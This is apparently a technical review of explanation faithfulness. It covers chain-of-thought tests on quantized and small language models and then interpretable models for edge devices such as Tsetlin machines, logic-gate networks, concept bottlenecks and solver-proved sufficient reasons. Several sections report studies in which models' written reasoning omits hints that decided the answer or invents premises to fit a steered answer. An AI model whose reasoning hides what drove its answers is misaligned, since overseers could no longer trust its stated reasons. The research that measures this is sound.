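If a model's reasoning produces its answer, damaging the reasoning should affect the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) describes four versions of this test from earlier work. The tester can ask for the answer with no reasoning, replace the reasoning with meaningless filler, insert a mistake or paraphrase it. If the answer stays the same in the first two tests, the model did not need the reasoning. An inserted mistake should change the answer, but a paraphrase should not. Mehta warns that asking for the answer alone may make the model process the question differently, so that test does not fully isolate the effect of removing the reasoning.

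Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, test one sentence at a time. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of steps that give the same answer alone. They combine the two as

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

which is 1 if every step is needed and none is enough alone. In one of their examples, a large model wrote nine steps about a film review containing the words "very, very slow" and rated it negative. Removing the step that said "very, very" strengthened the complaint flipped the rating to positive. Another model wrote five steps about the same review, and removing any one of them changed nothing. A reply with six steps needs about 15 extra runs, including three with the steps shuffled. These runs only have to produce a short answer, so a phone could manage them.

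Redundancy could also explain low necessity. If two steps each contain enough to settle the answer, removing either one has no effect, just as removing one of three high readings did not stop the motor's alarm. Basu and Chakraborty reply that with k independent routes to the answer, necessity can be at most 1/k. Because one large model had a necessity of 0.1%, they infer that it would need at least 1,000 routes, an absurd number. But their inequality sets a maximum number of routes, not a minimum. Two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because removing a step from one leaves the other intact. Low necessity therefore shows that no single step was essential, but not that the model ignored its reasoning.

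The film review also stays in the prompt during these tests, so a model can still work out the rating from it after a step is removed. An unchanged rating therefore shows only that the model can reach the rating without that step. The model may still have used the step when it was present.

### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

CC-SHAP, a test by Parcalabescu and Frank, uses SHAP to measure how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. Its score ranges from −1 to 1, and a high score means that the same parts contribute to both.

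Suppose vibration, temperature and current contribute 60%, 30% and 10% to the model's answer about the motor, but 10%, 30% and 60% to its explanation. The cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.21/0.46, or about 0.46, whereas identical lists would score 1. The low score suggests that the explanation does not describe what decided the answer.

CC-SHAP does not check what the explanation says. "Stop the motor, because the vibration is normal" could depend on exactly the same words in the log as a correct explanation, and would then get the same score. A truthful explanation can also score lower because it draws on inputs that the answer did not need, such as the name of the motor. The test takes many runs on altered inputs, so a developer would probably do it on a workbench. It also shares SHAP's problem of how to represent a missing input.

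### Six language models after quantization

*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* applied the hint, flip and CC-SHAP tests to quantized versions of four Qwen2.5 models (7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters) and two Llama3 models (8 and 70 billion). The five datasets cover health claims, common-sense questions, news articles, film reviews and pairs of sentences that may contradict each other. The models were prompted with "Let's think step by step" and wrote their reasons before the answer, so these reasons are chains of thought.

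The researchers compared each full-precision model with copies that had 4-bit or 8-bit weights, made by three quantization techniques. GPTQ estimates which rounding errors would most affect a layer's output and is designed to avoid them. AWQ protects the weights that matter most for typical inputs. The third technique, from the bitsandbytes software library, keeps unusually large values at 16 bits and rounds the rest.

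On average, the faithfulness of the written reasons fell by 3.9%, and the faithfulness of the proposed input changes fell by 1.5%. The quality of the explanations, which the paper scores partly by their similarity to explanations people wrote, fell by up to 4.4%. GPTQ at 8 bits preserved task accuracy best, AWQ preserved explanation quality best, and bitsandbytes at 8 bits preserved faithfulness best.

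One result is very bad, though the averages don't show it. The table shows hint test results (the percentage of explanations counted as faithful) and CC-SHAP scores for the sentence pairs, before and after 4-bit GPTQ quantization.

| Model | Hint test, full | Hint test, 4 bits | CC-SHAP, full | CC-SHAP, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.2 | 86.2 | 0.843 | 0.840 |
| Llama3-8B | 52.6 | 50.8 | 0.742 | 0.651 |
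| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.0 | 41.8 | 0.819 | 0.895 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.0 | 93.6 | 0.835 | 0.842 |
| Llama3-70B | 87.0 | 83.4 | 0.741 | 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.6 | 96.4 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

A quantized copy of Qwen2.5-14B lost more than half of its score on the hint test, and did about as badly on the health claims and common-sense questions. Over all 84 comparisons between a quantized copy and its original, the hint score fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Without this one copy, the average fall would be about 1.6 points. A developer who relied on the average would expect a small loss and could ship this copy. Checking accuracy on the pairs of sentences would not have revealed the problem, because the copy's accuracy there rose from 69.5% to 78.5%.

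This copy may not have become worse at explaining itself. The paper appears to divide by all explanations, including those for answers that the hint did not change, whereas Young counts only the answers that switched. If a hint changes 20 of 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those, the paper's method gives 90% and Young's gives 50%. If quantization makes the model easier to sway, so that the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 20, the first figure drops to 80% while the second stays at 50%. The collapse in Qwen2.5-14B's score could therefore come largely from a greater tendency to follow hints, which would be a different but still serious fault. Reporting both the share of answers that switched and the share of switches that the reasoning mentioned would show whether this was the cause.

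Even at 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of these models, would fill nearly all the memory of an entry-level phone. The paper found that larger models generally kept their explanations more faithful, and it recommends a larger quantized model over a smaller full-precision one when faithfulness is critical. That advice is sensible for a server, but a phone may not have enough memory for the larger model. If the trend continues below 7 billion parameters, phone-sized models would lose more faithfulness, but six models from two families are weak evidence for that prediction.

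### What people and AI judges thought

The researchers also asked 48 native English speakers to rate the trustworthiness and coherence of explanations from three of the Qwen models from 1 to 5. Each participant rated 15 explanations, and at least two people rated each explanation. The paper puts the loss from quantization at up to 8.5%, although some individual ratings fell further. Trust in the written reasons of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 3.47 to about 3.0 in all three quantized versions that people rated. Trust in the input changes that Qwen2.5-72B proposed fell from 4.30 to between 2.92 and 3.40. There were exceptions, such as an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-32B whose written reasons people trusted slightly more than the original's.

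These ratings measure plausibility, because the participants saw the sentences and the explanation but could not know what the model had relied on. A fluent explanation that left out a decisive hint could have earned a 5. The study is good evidence that quantization can make explanations less convincing to users. That matters for a product, but it is a separate question from whether the explanations are true.

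Three large language models then rated the same explanations, but their ratings did not match the human ones. People rated the trustworthiness of Qwen2.5-7B's written reasons at 3.47 for the original model and 2.98 for the AWQ copy, while DeepSeek-R1 rated them at 4.93 and 5.00. Nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's scores were close to the maximum, so they could show little of any decline.

None of the correlations between AI and human ratings of the written reasons was statistically significant, although the highest was about 0.51. Each correlation was based on only 12 combinations of model and precision, so it would have needed to reach about 0.58 to be significant. The experiment therefore can't rule out moderate agreement on the written reasons. For the proposed input changes, the correlations were weak or negative. Two of the AI judges agreed closely on the trustworthiness of the written reasons,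 with a correlation of 0.86, so agreement among AI judges is poor evidence that people would agree with them.

### Models small enough for a phone

Basu and Chakraborty ran their step-removal test on six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 examples per task. The averages differ sharply between tasks.

| Task | Necessity | Sufficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating film reviews | 8% | 76% | 0.019 |
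| Arithmetic word problems | 55% | 14% | 0.473 |

A small model can often rate a review without using the steps it writes, but in arithmetic it needs the intermediate results. Some of the difference comes from the tasks themselves. A rating has only two possible values, so a model that guesses after losing a step will repeat its earlier answer about half the time, while a guessed number will almost never match. Even so, a necessity of 55% is decent evidence that small models use much of their written arithmetic. The result for reviews gives no similar evidence that a phone assistant relies on the reasons it gives for marking a message as hostile.

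They also measured attention inside 4-bit copies of three small models to see whether the answer drew on the content of the reasoning. In Qwen3-0.6B, their measure of attention to the arithmetic steps was 23% whether the sentences were in order or shuffled. In Qwen3-8B, it was 26% in order and 19% shuffled, and in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it was 9% in order and 3% shuffled. They conclude that the smallest model responds to the position of the reasoning, not its content. But the shuffled sentences still contain the same numbers, so the Qwen3-0.6B result shows only that this measure did not change with sentence order.

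Cox and colleagues tested whether small models decide before they reason. They gave five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters four kinds of question with two possible answers, and trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations just before the reasoning began. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen2.5-3B, the score was 0.996 on spotting anachronisms and 0.998 on judging social behaviour, but only 0.690 on logic puzzles. Reasoning raised this model's accuracy on the logic puzzles from 72.4% to 83.2% but left its accuracy on anachronisms at 78.8%. Between these two tasks, the answer was harder to predict in advance on the one where reasoning helped. But reasoning helped about as much with questions about sports (69.8% to 81.0%), where the probe still scored 0.903, so the pattern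 is not strict.

The probe could read an answer from the activations even if the model later ignored it, so the researchers also pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found. This flipped answers more often than pushing in random directions. Sometimes the model then wrote false premises that fit its new answer, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion did not follow from them. The researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so the push may have affected that answer directly as well as any earlier decision.

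Larger models seem to settle on an answer even sooner. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with four smaller models distilled from it. At points throughout the reasoning, they used probes to predict the final answer, cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an answer, and had another language model judge whether the text so far indicated one.

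On general-knowledge questions, the probe for the full DeepSeek-R1 could predict the answer very early, well before the text revealed it. For the distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The gap between what the probe could predict and what the text revealed was also smaller in the distilled models, particularly early on. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that smaller models write more faithful reasoning, because the same questions are harder for them and they need the steps. On much harder science questions, the probe and the text progressed toward the answer at almost the same rate for the full DeepSeek-R1 too.

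This is encouraging for models on phones, but size may not fully explain it. The results for 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were nearly the same, and the largest model differed from the others in training as well as size. Reasoning can also be unfaithful when the decision comes late. For example, a hint could determine the model's answer halfway through without appearing in the written reasoning.

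The difficulty of the task for each model explains the apparent conflict between these results and those of Cox and colleagues better than model size alone. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had usually settled on an answer before it began writing, chose between two options on fairly easy tasks, while the distilled model faced four options on questions that demand a lot of knowledge. Compression could also change how difficult a task is for a model, so a developer should repeat the test on the quantized copy with the questions its users will ask.

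### Different verdicts on the same model

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, distinguish tests of whether the answer depends on the reasoning from tests of whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the model. Other tests examine the individual steps and how they fit together. A model can pass one kind of test and fail another. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a false calculation that ends in the hinted answer, and the model then reads its answer off the last line. The model passes a test that removes the steps, because its answer depended on them, but fails a test that checks whether the reasoning discloses the hint, because the calculation never mentions it.

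Such a conflict occurred in the quantized copy of Qwen2.5-14B, whose hint score fell sharply while its CC-SHAP score rose from 0.819 to 0.895. Both results can be true if the same parts of the input influenced the answer and the reasoning, but the reasoning did not acknowledge that influence.

Removing the reasoning and corrupting it can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether it affects a model's answers. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. The models did not need reasoning to answer those questions, but they followed misleading reasoning.

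Some disagreements come from the scoring. In *Lie to Me*, Young scored the same responses in two ways. In the first, a language model judged whether, according to the reasoning, the answer depended on the hint. The second accepted certain key phrases as sufficient and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of language models. The choice of method changed which model ranked as more faithful. OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 56.9% by the first method and 80.2% by the second, while its 32-billion-parameter relative scored 81.0% and 71.9%. Basu and Chakraborty found that their own software had been extracting the wrong words as a model's answer. Correcting this cut one large model's measured necessity on news articles from 73% to 3.5%.

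The result of the check also depends on which text the tester reads. Many reasoning models write a long thinking text, then a separate answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted answer. The words appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases and only in the answer in 0.5%. The thinking-only share was 58.9% for OLMo-3-7B-Think and 32.2% for Nemotron-Nano-9B.

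The search counted ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which a long thinking text may well contain by chance, so the true gap could be smaller. But when a phone app hides the thinking text, the user sees only the answer. A hint mentioned in the hidden text does not make the explanation in the answer more complete, so the tester should score the words the user will see.

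## Models whose reasons can be read or proved exactly

Heatmaps and the reasons a language model writes after answering are calculated separately from the decisions themselves, so someone has to check that the explanations match the decisions. Developers can avoid most of this checking by shipping a model that people can read directly, such as the deployed motor detector, where anyone can work out by hand why 3v + 3t + c reached 4. Readable models are harder to find for the jobs that developers usually give to neural networks.

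### The case against ordinary networks

In *Explainable AI*, Literal Labs argues for special architectures as a vendor of models made of logical rules for small devices. It makes three claims, each only partly true: that a neural network needs a separate explainer such as SHAP, that a device with a 32 MHz processor and 256 KB of RAM can't run SHAP in real time, and that SHAP's result is an approximation, which may be wrong for the decision an auditor asks about.

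Most networks need a separate explainer, but developers can design a network that produces its own explanation scores. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) changed a vision transformer so that image patches no longer exchange information. Only a separate summary vector gathers information from the patches, so the score for a class is exactly the sum of one contribution per patch, and those contributions form the heatmap. The redesigned model loses some accuracy. A patch's contribution also doesn't equal the effect of removing that patch, because the attention weights on the patches must add up to 1, so removing one changes the weights of all the others.

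How long an explainer takes depends on how fast the network runs. LIME is slow on a camera that needs 50 ms per run, but many sensor networks are much faster. *Human Activity Recognition on Microcontrollers with Quantized and Adaptive Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks that recognize activities from motion sensors in 9 microseconds to 16 ms, so LIME's thousand runs would take between 9 ms and 16 seconds. A device can also log the input that triggered an alarm, so that the explainer can run on a workbench computer with an exact copy of the model.

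Ordinary neural networks can fit on small hardware. *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems* (2026) reviews 25 studies, 14 of which used convolutional networks. Nguyen and Hy describe MK-UNet, a network with only 27,000 parameters that outlines structures in medical images.

LIME and KernelSHAP produce approximations that need validating, and readable rules need some validation too. Someone has to confirm that the device runs the printed rules and that each input measures what its name suggests. The first check is much easier than testing a heatmap because it only requires comparing two files. This is an advantage if the readable model is accurate enough, fits on the device and stays short enough to read.

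### Decision trees and rule lists

At each node, a decision tree compares one input value with a learned threshold and takes the left or right branch, until it reaches a leaf that holds the decision. The path, such as "vibration above its limit, temperature above its limit, so alarm", is an exact explanation because the device made only those comparisons. A rule list tests if-then rules in order and applies the first one that fits. If the tenth rule applies, the full reason includes the fact that the first nine did not fit.

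The exact path through a decision tree can still contain a condition that makes no difference. The motor's reference model raises the alarm whenever vibration is high. A tree that tests temperature first and then vibration on both branches could make the same decisions. For a hot motor with high vibration, its path would be "temperature high, vibration high", although the temperature could not have changed the result.

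A single tree tends to learn quirks of its training data, so developers usually combine several. A random forest adds up the votes of trees trained on random parts of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees that correct the errors of earlier ones. In *Dynamic Decision Tree Ensembles for Energy-Efficient Inference on IoT Edge Nodes*, Daghero, Burrello and colleagues (2023) ran both on GAP8, a low-power chip with eight computing cores and 512 kB of main on-chip memory. The table shows their random forests.

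| Task | Trees | Nodes visited per decision | Score | Memory | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand gestures from muscle signals | 32 | 348 | 77% | 336 kB | 4.90 µJ |
| Hard-disk failures | 9 | 155 | 79% | 308 kB | 1.07 µJ |
| Daily activities and falls | 10 | 136 | 67% | 292 kB | 2.93 µJ |

The score is balanced accuracy for gestures and activities, and the F1 score (which combines missed failures and false alarms) for disks. The gesture figures are averages over separate forests for 27 people.

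These forests use very little energy, but no technician will read 136 comparisons to find out why a phone reported a fall. Daghero and colleagues also let the device stop evaluating trees once those already evaluated agreed clearly enough. For gestures, this cut the nodes visited from 348 to 175 without lowering the score. It also shortens the explanation, which must then include the stopping rule.

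Compression can also change a forest's decisions. Rounding to 8 bits sharply lowered the F1 score for disk failures because it changed thresholds or votes. A decision path printed from the full-precision forest can therefore misdescribe the decision made on the device, just as an old heatmap can.

The activity-recognition networks needed between 0.05 and 61.59 µJ per decision and at most 23.17 kB of memory. The tests differed, so these figures don't show which kind of model is better, but even the largest of those networks needed less than a tenth of the memory of the forests in the table. *Two-stage Human Activity Recognition on Microcontrollers with Decision Trees and CNNs* (2022) uses a decision tree for easy inputs and a convolutional network for the rest, which saved up to 67.7% of the energy at equal accuracy. This is an awkward compromise for explanations, because the network handles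 the decisions that people are most likely to question.

### Tsetlin machines

A Tsetlin machine decides by a vote of logical clauses. It first turns every input into yes-or-no conditions, such as "temperature above 80 degrees". A clause joins some of these conditions, or their opposites, with "and". Each class has its own clauses. When a clause matches the input, it votes for the class if it belongs to one half of them and against the class if it belongs to the other. The class with the highest total wins.

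During training, every clause has one counter for each condition and another for its opposite. Rewards and penalties move each counter up or down, and the clause includes a condition or its opposite while the corresponding counter is above the midpoint. These counters are the Tsetlin automata that give the method its name.

The three clauses "v and t", "v and c", and "t and c" can together reproduce the deployed motor detector. Each clause that matches adds a vote for the alarm, and one vote is enough to raise it. When all three readings are high, all three clauses match, so a technician can see that the alarm would stay on if any one reading were no longer high. SHAP scores of ⅓ for each reading do not show this directly.

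The method can find such rules in very noisy data. Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026), in *torchtsetlin*, used a task with 12 yes-or-no inputs, in which the label depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Although 40% of the training labels were wrong, the machine reached 100% accuracy on clean data, and their software could print the correct rules. (Granmo invented the Tsetlin machine.)

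Duan, Shafik and Yakovlev (2025), in *ETHEREAL*, compared several kinds of model on an STM32 microcontroller. Their binarized network restricts weights and activations to −1 and +1. Their compressed Tsetlin machine removes conditions that appear in clauses both for and against the same class, then trains again to restore any that were useful. These are the results for recognizing gestures from muscle signals:

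| Model | Accuracy | Time | Memory | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 77.7% | 0.026 s | 1,395 kB | 6.1 mJ |
| Binarized network | 81.1% | 1.51 s | 643 kB | 356 mJ |
| Tsetlin machine | 86.0% | 0.72 s | 1,002 kB | 179 mJ |
| Compressed Tsetlin machine | 84.1% | 0.44 s | 581 kB | 111 mJ |

The compressed Tsetlin machine used less than a third of the binarized network's energy, but 18 times as much as the forest. On faults in electric motor drives, the forest again used less energy than the Tsetlin machine (7.8 mJ against 238 mJ) and was also more accurate (88.9% against 85.1%). The Tsetlin machine's advantage over the forest was that it used less memory.

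The chip and the software affect energy use at least as much as the type of model does. Daghero and colleagues' gesture forest used about 1,250 times less energy on GAP8 than the one on the STM32, although the gesture tasks were different. Daghero and colleagues generated optimized C code, while Duan and colleagues deployed their Tsetlin machines with MicroPython, which is convenient but usually slower than C.

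Shafik and Yakovlev also founded Literal Labs, according to Newcastle University's *Spinout secures funding to develop energy-efficient logic-based AI* (2025). That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the comparison favours their method because it leaves out an 8-bit convolutional network, which a developer would most likely ship instead.

Binarized networks can be very weak baselines for Tsetlin machines. In Gupta, Bhatia and colleagues' *Low-Energy Reduced RISC-V Instruction Subset Processor for Tsetlin Machine Inference* (2026), which Shafik also co-wrote, a Tsetlin machine scored 88.18% on telling animals from other objects in photographs, against 60.0% for a binarized network. Six of the ten equally common categories of photograph are animals, so a program that always answered "animal" would also score 60%, and the binarized network had probably learned nothing. On the other five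 tasks, the best Tsetlin machine scored between 0.6 points below and 8.2 points above the binarized network.

### Logic-gate networks

A logic-gate network is built from the operations that computer chips use. Each gate takes two bits and returns one, and there are 16 possible functions, including "and", "or" and "exactly one". The connections between gates are fixed at random, and training chooses the function of each gate. During training, a gate computes a weighted mixture of all 16 functions,

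y = Σᵢ pᵢ fᵢ(a, b), for i = 1 to 16

where a and b are the two inputs and pᵢ is the current weight of function fᵢ. Because the mixture changes smoothly, ordinary gradient training can adjust the weights. Afterwards, each gate keeps only its most heavily weighted function. The last layer assigns a group of bits to each class, and the class with the most bits switched on wins.

The deployed motor detector can be written as a circuit of four gates: (v and t) or (c and (v or t)). An engineer could read this circuit, and it would completely explain every alarm.

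Dharia, Smith and Valderrama (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Gate Networks for Low-Latency EEG Classification on Edge Devices*, tested larger circuits on recordings of brain activity. Their smallest network for detecting dementia had 3,064 gates. They could count the types of gate in each layer, but they describe extracting clinically meaningful rules as an open challenge. The circuits therefore describe exactly how the model decides, but doctors cannot yet use them as reasons.

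The logic-gate network was 2.9 times as fast as an ordinary one in the headline result, which compares the largest version of each. But the ordinary network became less accurate as it grew, so a developer would have shipped a small one. In detecting Alzheimer's disease, the best logic-gate network was more accurate than the best ordinary one (an F1 score of 80.2% against 74.8%) and smaller (44 KB against 195 KB), but slower (0.191 ms against 0.107 ms). Storing the ordinary network at 8 bits instead of 32 would reduce it to about 49 KB, which would nearly eliminate the difference in size.

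The difference in score amounts to roughly three or four of the 65 people in the test, so it could easily change with another group. For recognizing emotions in Chinese participants, the ordinary network scored clearly higher at the smallest size (62.3% against 54.8%) and about the same at the largest (61.3% against 61.0%). Dharia and colleagues measured the times on the processor of a Jetson Orin Nano, which is far more powerful than a microcontroller, and did not report energy use.

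A chip made for one network could save a lot of energy. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) estimates, from a chip layout, 2 nJ per handwritten digit, which is one twenty-fifth of the energy of the smallest activity-recognition network. But a circuit fixed in silicon is hard to correct if someone later finds a fault in its logic.

On very small microcontrollers, a close relative of these networks can also outperform trees. *Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks* (2024) builds models from small lookup tables and compares them with boosted trees on an Elegoo Nano. The lookup-table models were on average 5.4% more accurate, partly because the code for the trees quickly filled the board's memory. However, lookup tables are harder to read than the trees and no easier to read than gates.

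### Exact rules that nobody can read

Duan and colleagues trained a Tsetlin machine to recognize handwritten digits, using 100 clauses for each of the ten digits. The clauses averaged 36.3 conditions each, or about 36,300 in total. Compression reduced the total to about 19,400 and lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 95.0%. Both versions explain every decision exactly but are too long to read. A machine that Thambawita and colleagues trained on the same kind of digits was more accurate, at 97.9%, but had 20,000 clauses.

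A person who reads only the clauses that matched can also be misled. Duan and colleagues found that conditions about pixels near the edge of the image, which do little to identify the digit, often appeared in clauses both for and against the same digit. Their effects largely cancel out in the vote, but they seem important to a reader who looks at only one clause.

Shorter clauses are easier to read, and sometimes shortening them doesn't reduce accuracy. In *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size*, Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues (2023) set a soft limit on the number of conditions per clause and found that accuracy rose on three text datasets. On a daily activity recognition task, Duan and colleagues' compression cut the average clause from 66 conditions to 8, while accuracy fell only from 88.3% to 87.6%.

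Using fewer clauses can lower accuracy. Gupta and colleagues' machine for recognizing phases of a gesture scored 75.9% with 300 clauses per class and 64.2% with 50. On pictures of clothing, the same reduction lowered the score by about two points. A developer can measure this trade-off before choosing a model, and should count the conditions as well as the clauses.

People can't inspect thousands of clauses one by one, so *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines* (2020) offers formulas that summarize them as importance scores for each input. The formulas are quick to compute, but as with any other attribution, somebody has to show that the summary supports the conclusion a user draws from it.

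Hand-made inputs can also make a model look more transparent than it is. In Literal Labs' example of a readable rule, one condition is that the vibration between 200 and 400 Hz is high. An engineer must choose that band and the limit for "high", and software must extract the band from the raw signal before the rule can use it. If electrical noise from the sensor falls in the same band, the explanation that the input was high will be accurate, but the technician will wrongly conclude that the motor was vibrating. Dharia and colleagues' networks likewise received 95 precomputed measures of brain activity instead of the raw recording.

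Hand-made features are often sensible and easy to test, but an exact explanation of the last step covers only that step. Nobody knows how to write good features for photographs by hand, so developers either give the rules raw pixels, which makes the rules meaningless to most readers, or let a network compute the features.

### Decisions that go through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network to recognize concepts that people have names for, then bases its decision only on those concepts. For example, the network might score a photograph of a bearing for "rust", "crack" and "missing ball". A simpler part of the model, often a weighted sum, then uses those scores to accept or reject the bearing. If the network mistakes a scratch for a crack, an inspector can set "crack" to 0 and see how the decision changes.

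A concept's score can also contain information about something other than the concept. A hard bottleneck passes on only 0 or 1, but a soft one passes on a number such as 0.83. The network could score "rust" at 0.83 when the seal is faulty and at 0.81 when it is not. A person reads both scores as "probably rusty", but the second part of the model can learn to reject the bearing at 0.83 but not at 0.81. The rust score then leaks information about the seal, which the explanation doesn't mention.

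*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c is the hard concepts, ĉ is the soft scores and H measures the remaining uncertainty. If accepted and rejected bearings are equally common among those marked "rusty", knowing the hard concept leaves one bit of uncertainty. If the exact score then settles the matter, the leakage is one bit. Accuracy on the concepts gives no warning, because 0.81 and 0.83 both count as correct for a rusty bearing.

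*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) uses artificial data to demonstrate the problem. The concepts in this data contain no information about the label, so a model that decided only through them would have to guess. The model was still highly accurate with soft scores, but its accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing, with hard concepts.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage in four architectures with two scores, both of which should be zero. The first is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the concept's true value does. The second is the extra information that predicted concepts carry about each other.

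| Architecture | Extra information about the label | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. This is the only reason it has the best leakage score, and it also makes the concepts, which leak almost nothing, a poor guide to how the model decided. A leakage score is therefore useful only after the tester has confirmed that the decision depends on the concepts. The experiment trained each architecture only once, so small differences between the scores mean little.

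Hard concepts are the obvious remedy, and they can reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026), they lowered it by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points on three photo datasets. Quantizing the model to 8 bits would not make the concepts hard, because each concept could still take 256 values.

Hard concepts do not show why the network reported a concept. It may set "rust" to 1 because of the colour of the housing, and only the tests used on any other network can reveal this. Corrections can also have unexpected effects if a model links concepts. In Park's own design, correcting one concept changes the probabilities of the others, which makes sense when a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat. The inspector then has to recheck every concept after each correction.

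*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If a list for classifying animals leaves out "scales", a model without leakage will be poor at identifying reptiles, whereas one with some leakage can be accurate and still respond properly to corrections. The paper proposes training the model to predict well when people have supplied all the correct concepts.

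That is a good defence of using leaky models to make decisions with human help, but a weaker defence of their explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But if the model uses only hard concepts, their values still determine its decision, even when that decision is wrong. With leakage, two bearings can have identical lists of concepts and get different decisions. A simple test on the device is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 and rerun the last part of the model. If the decision changes, the listed concepts were not the whole reason for it.

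### Proving a sufficient reason

A long set of rules, or even a network that nobody can read, can still have a short explanation for one decision. The explanation names a few inputs and comes with a proof that the other inputs could not have changed the result.

Let κ be the model, a the input and κ(a) the decision. A set S of inputs is a sufficient reason if

κ(x) = κ(a) for every possible x with xᵢ = aᵢ for all i in S

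A set of inputs S is a sufficient reason for a decision if the decision stays the same whenever the inputs in S keep their values, even if the other inputs change. The reason is minimal if removing any input from S makes it insufficient.

When all three of the motor's readings are high, the reference model's alarm has one minimal reason, {v}, because it depends only on vibration. The deployed model raises an alarm when any two readings are high, so its alarm has three minimal reasons: {v, t}, {v, c} and {t, c}.

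A removal test tries a few altered inputs, but this definition covers every possible one. A program can check all eight cases when there are three yes-or-no features, but 100 features give 2¹⁰⁰ cases, too many to check one by one. To avoid listing them, the tester writes the model as a logical formula and uses a solver to search for an input that agrees with a on S but gets a different decision. The solver either returns such a counterexample or proves that none exists.

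To find a minimal reason, the tester starts with all the inputs and tries to drop them one at a time. For the deployed motor detector, the steps are:

1. Drop v and fix t = 1 and c = 1. The score is at least 3 + 1 = 4, so the alarm is certain and v can go.
2. Drop t and fix only c = 1. The input (0, 0, 1) scores 1 and gives no alarm, so t has to stay.
3. Drop c and fix only t = 1. The input (0, 1, 0) scores 3 and gives no alarm, so c has to stay.

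The result is {t, c}. Trying the inputs in a different order can give either of the other two reasons. With d inputs, the procedure calls the solver at most d times. It always finds a minimal reason, though not necessarily the shortest one.

Asking the solver the same question reveals an explanation taken from the wrong model. If the alarm comes with the reference model's reason, {v}, the solver returns the counterexample (1, 0, 0), which scores only 3 on the deployed model. A technician can run that input on the device to confirm that the explanation is false.

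In a decision tree, a set of inputs is sufficient if every leaf with a different decision conflicts with at least one of their values. A program can check this by going through the leaves, without a general solver. With 1,000 leaves and 20 inputs, finding a minimal reason takes at most 20,000 leaf checks, which is feasible even on a microcontroller. For the tree that tests temperature first, this also removes the unnecessary temperature condition from the reason.

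Forests are harder to analyze than single trees because the trees vote together. Ten trees with 100 leaves each have up to 10²⁰ combinations of leaves, although many are impossible because their conditions conflict, and a good solver can rule out large groups at once. Tsetlin machines and logic-gate networks already consist of logic, so they are easy to translate into formulas for a solver, even when a person can't follow them. In a binarized network, each neuron counts matching bits and compares the total with a threshold, which also translates exactly. An 8-bit network needs much larger formulas because they must encode every multiplication, rounding and clipping step.

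A solver's running time grows exponentially in the worst case, but the structure of the network and the particular input can make the problem much easier, so the number of neurons alone does not determine whether the solver will finish. A developer has to try it on the deployed model with a time limit. If the solver runs out of time while checking an input, the tester can keep that input in the final reason, which is still proved to be sufficient but may be longer than necessary.

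"Every possible x" should also include only inputs that can occur. Dharia and colleagues' circuits represent each measure of brain activity with 15 bits that switch on in order, like the marks on a thermometer. Without this constraint, a solver can return a counterexample in which the tenth bit is on and the ninth is off, which no recording can produce. Adding the constraint gives shorter and more relevant reasons.

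Restrictions based on experience are riskier. If a motor has always run hot when it vibrated, the tester could exclude every input with v = 1 and t = 0. Then {v} becomes a sufficient reason for the deployed model's alarm, because high vibration guarantees high temperature and the score is at least 6. But a better fan could later keep the motor cool while it vibrates, and the proof would no longer hold. The tester therefore has to list the excluded inputs alongside any proved explanation.

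### Where SHAP and proof disagree

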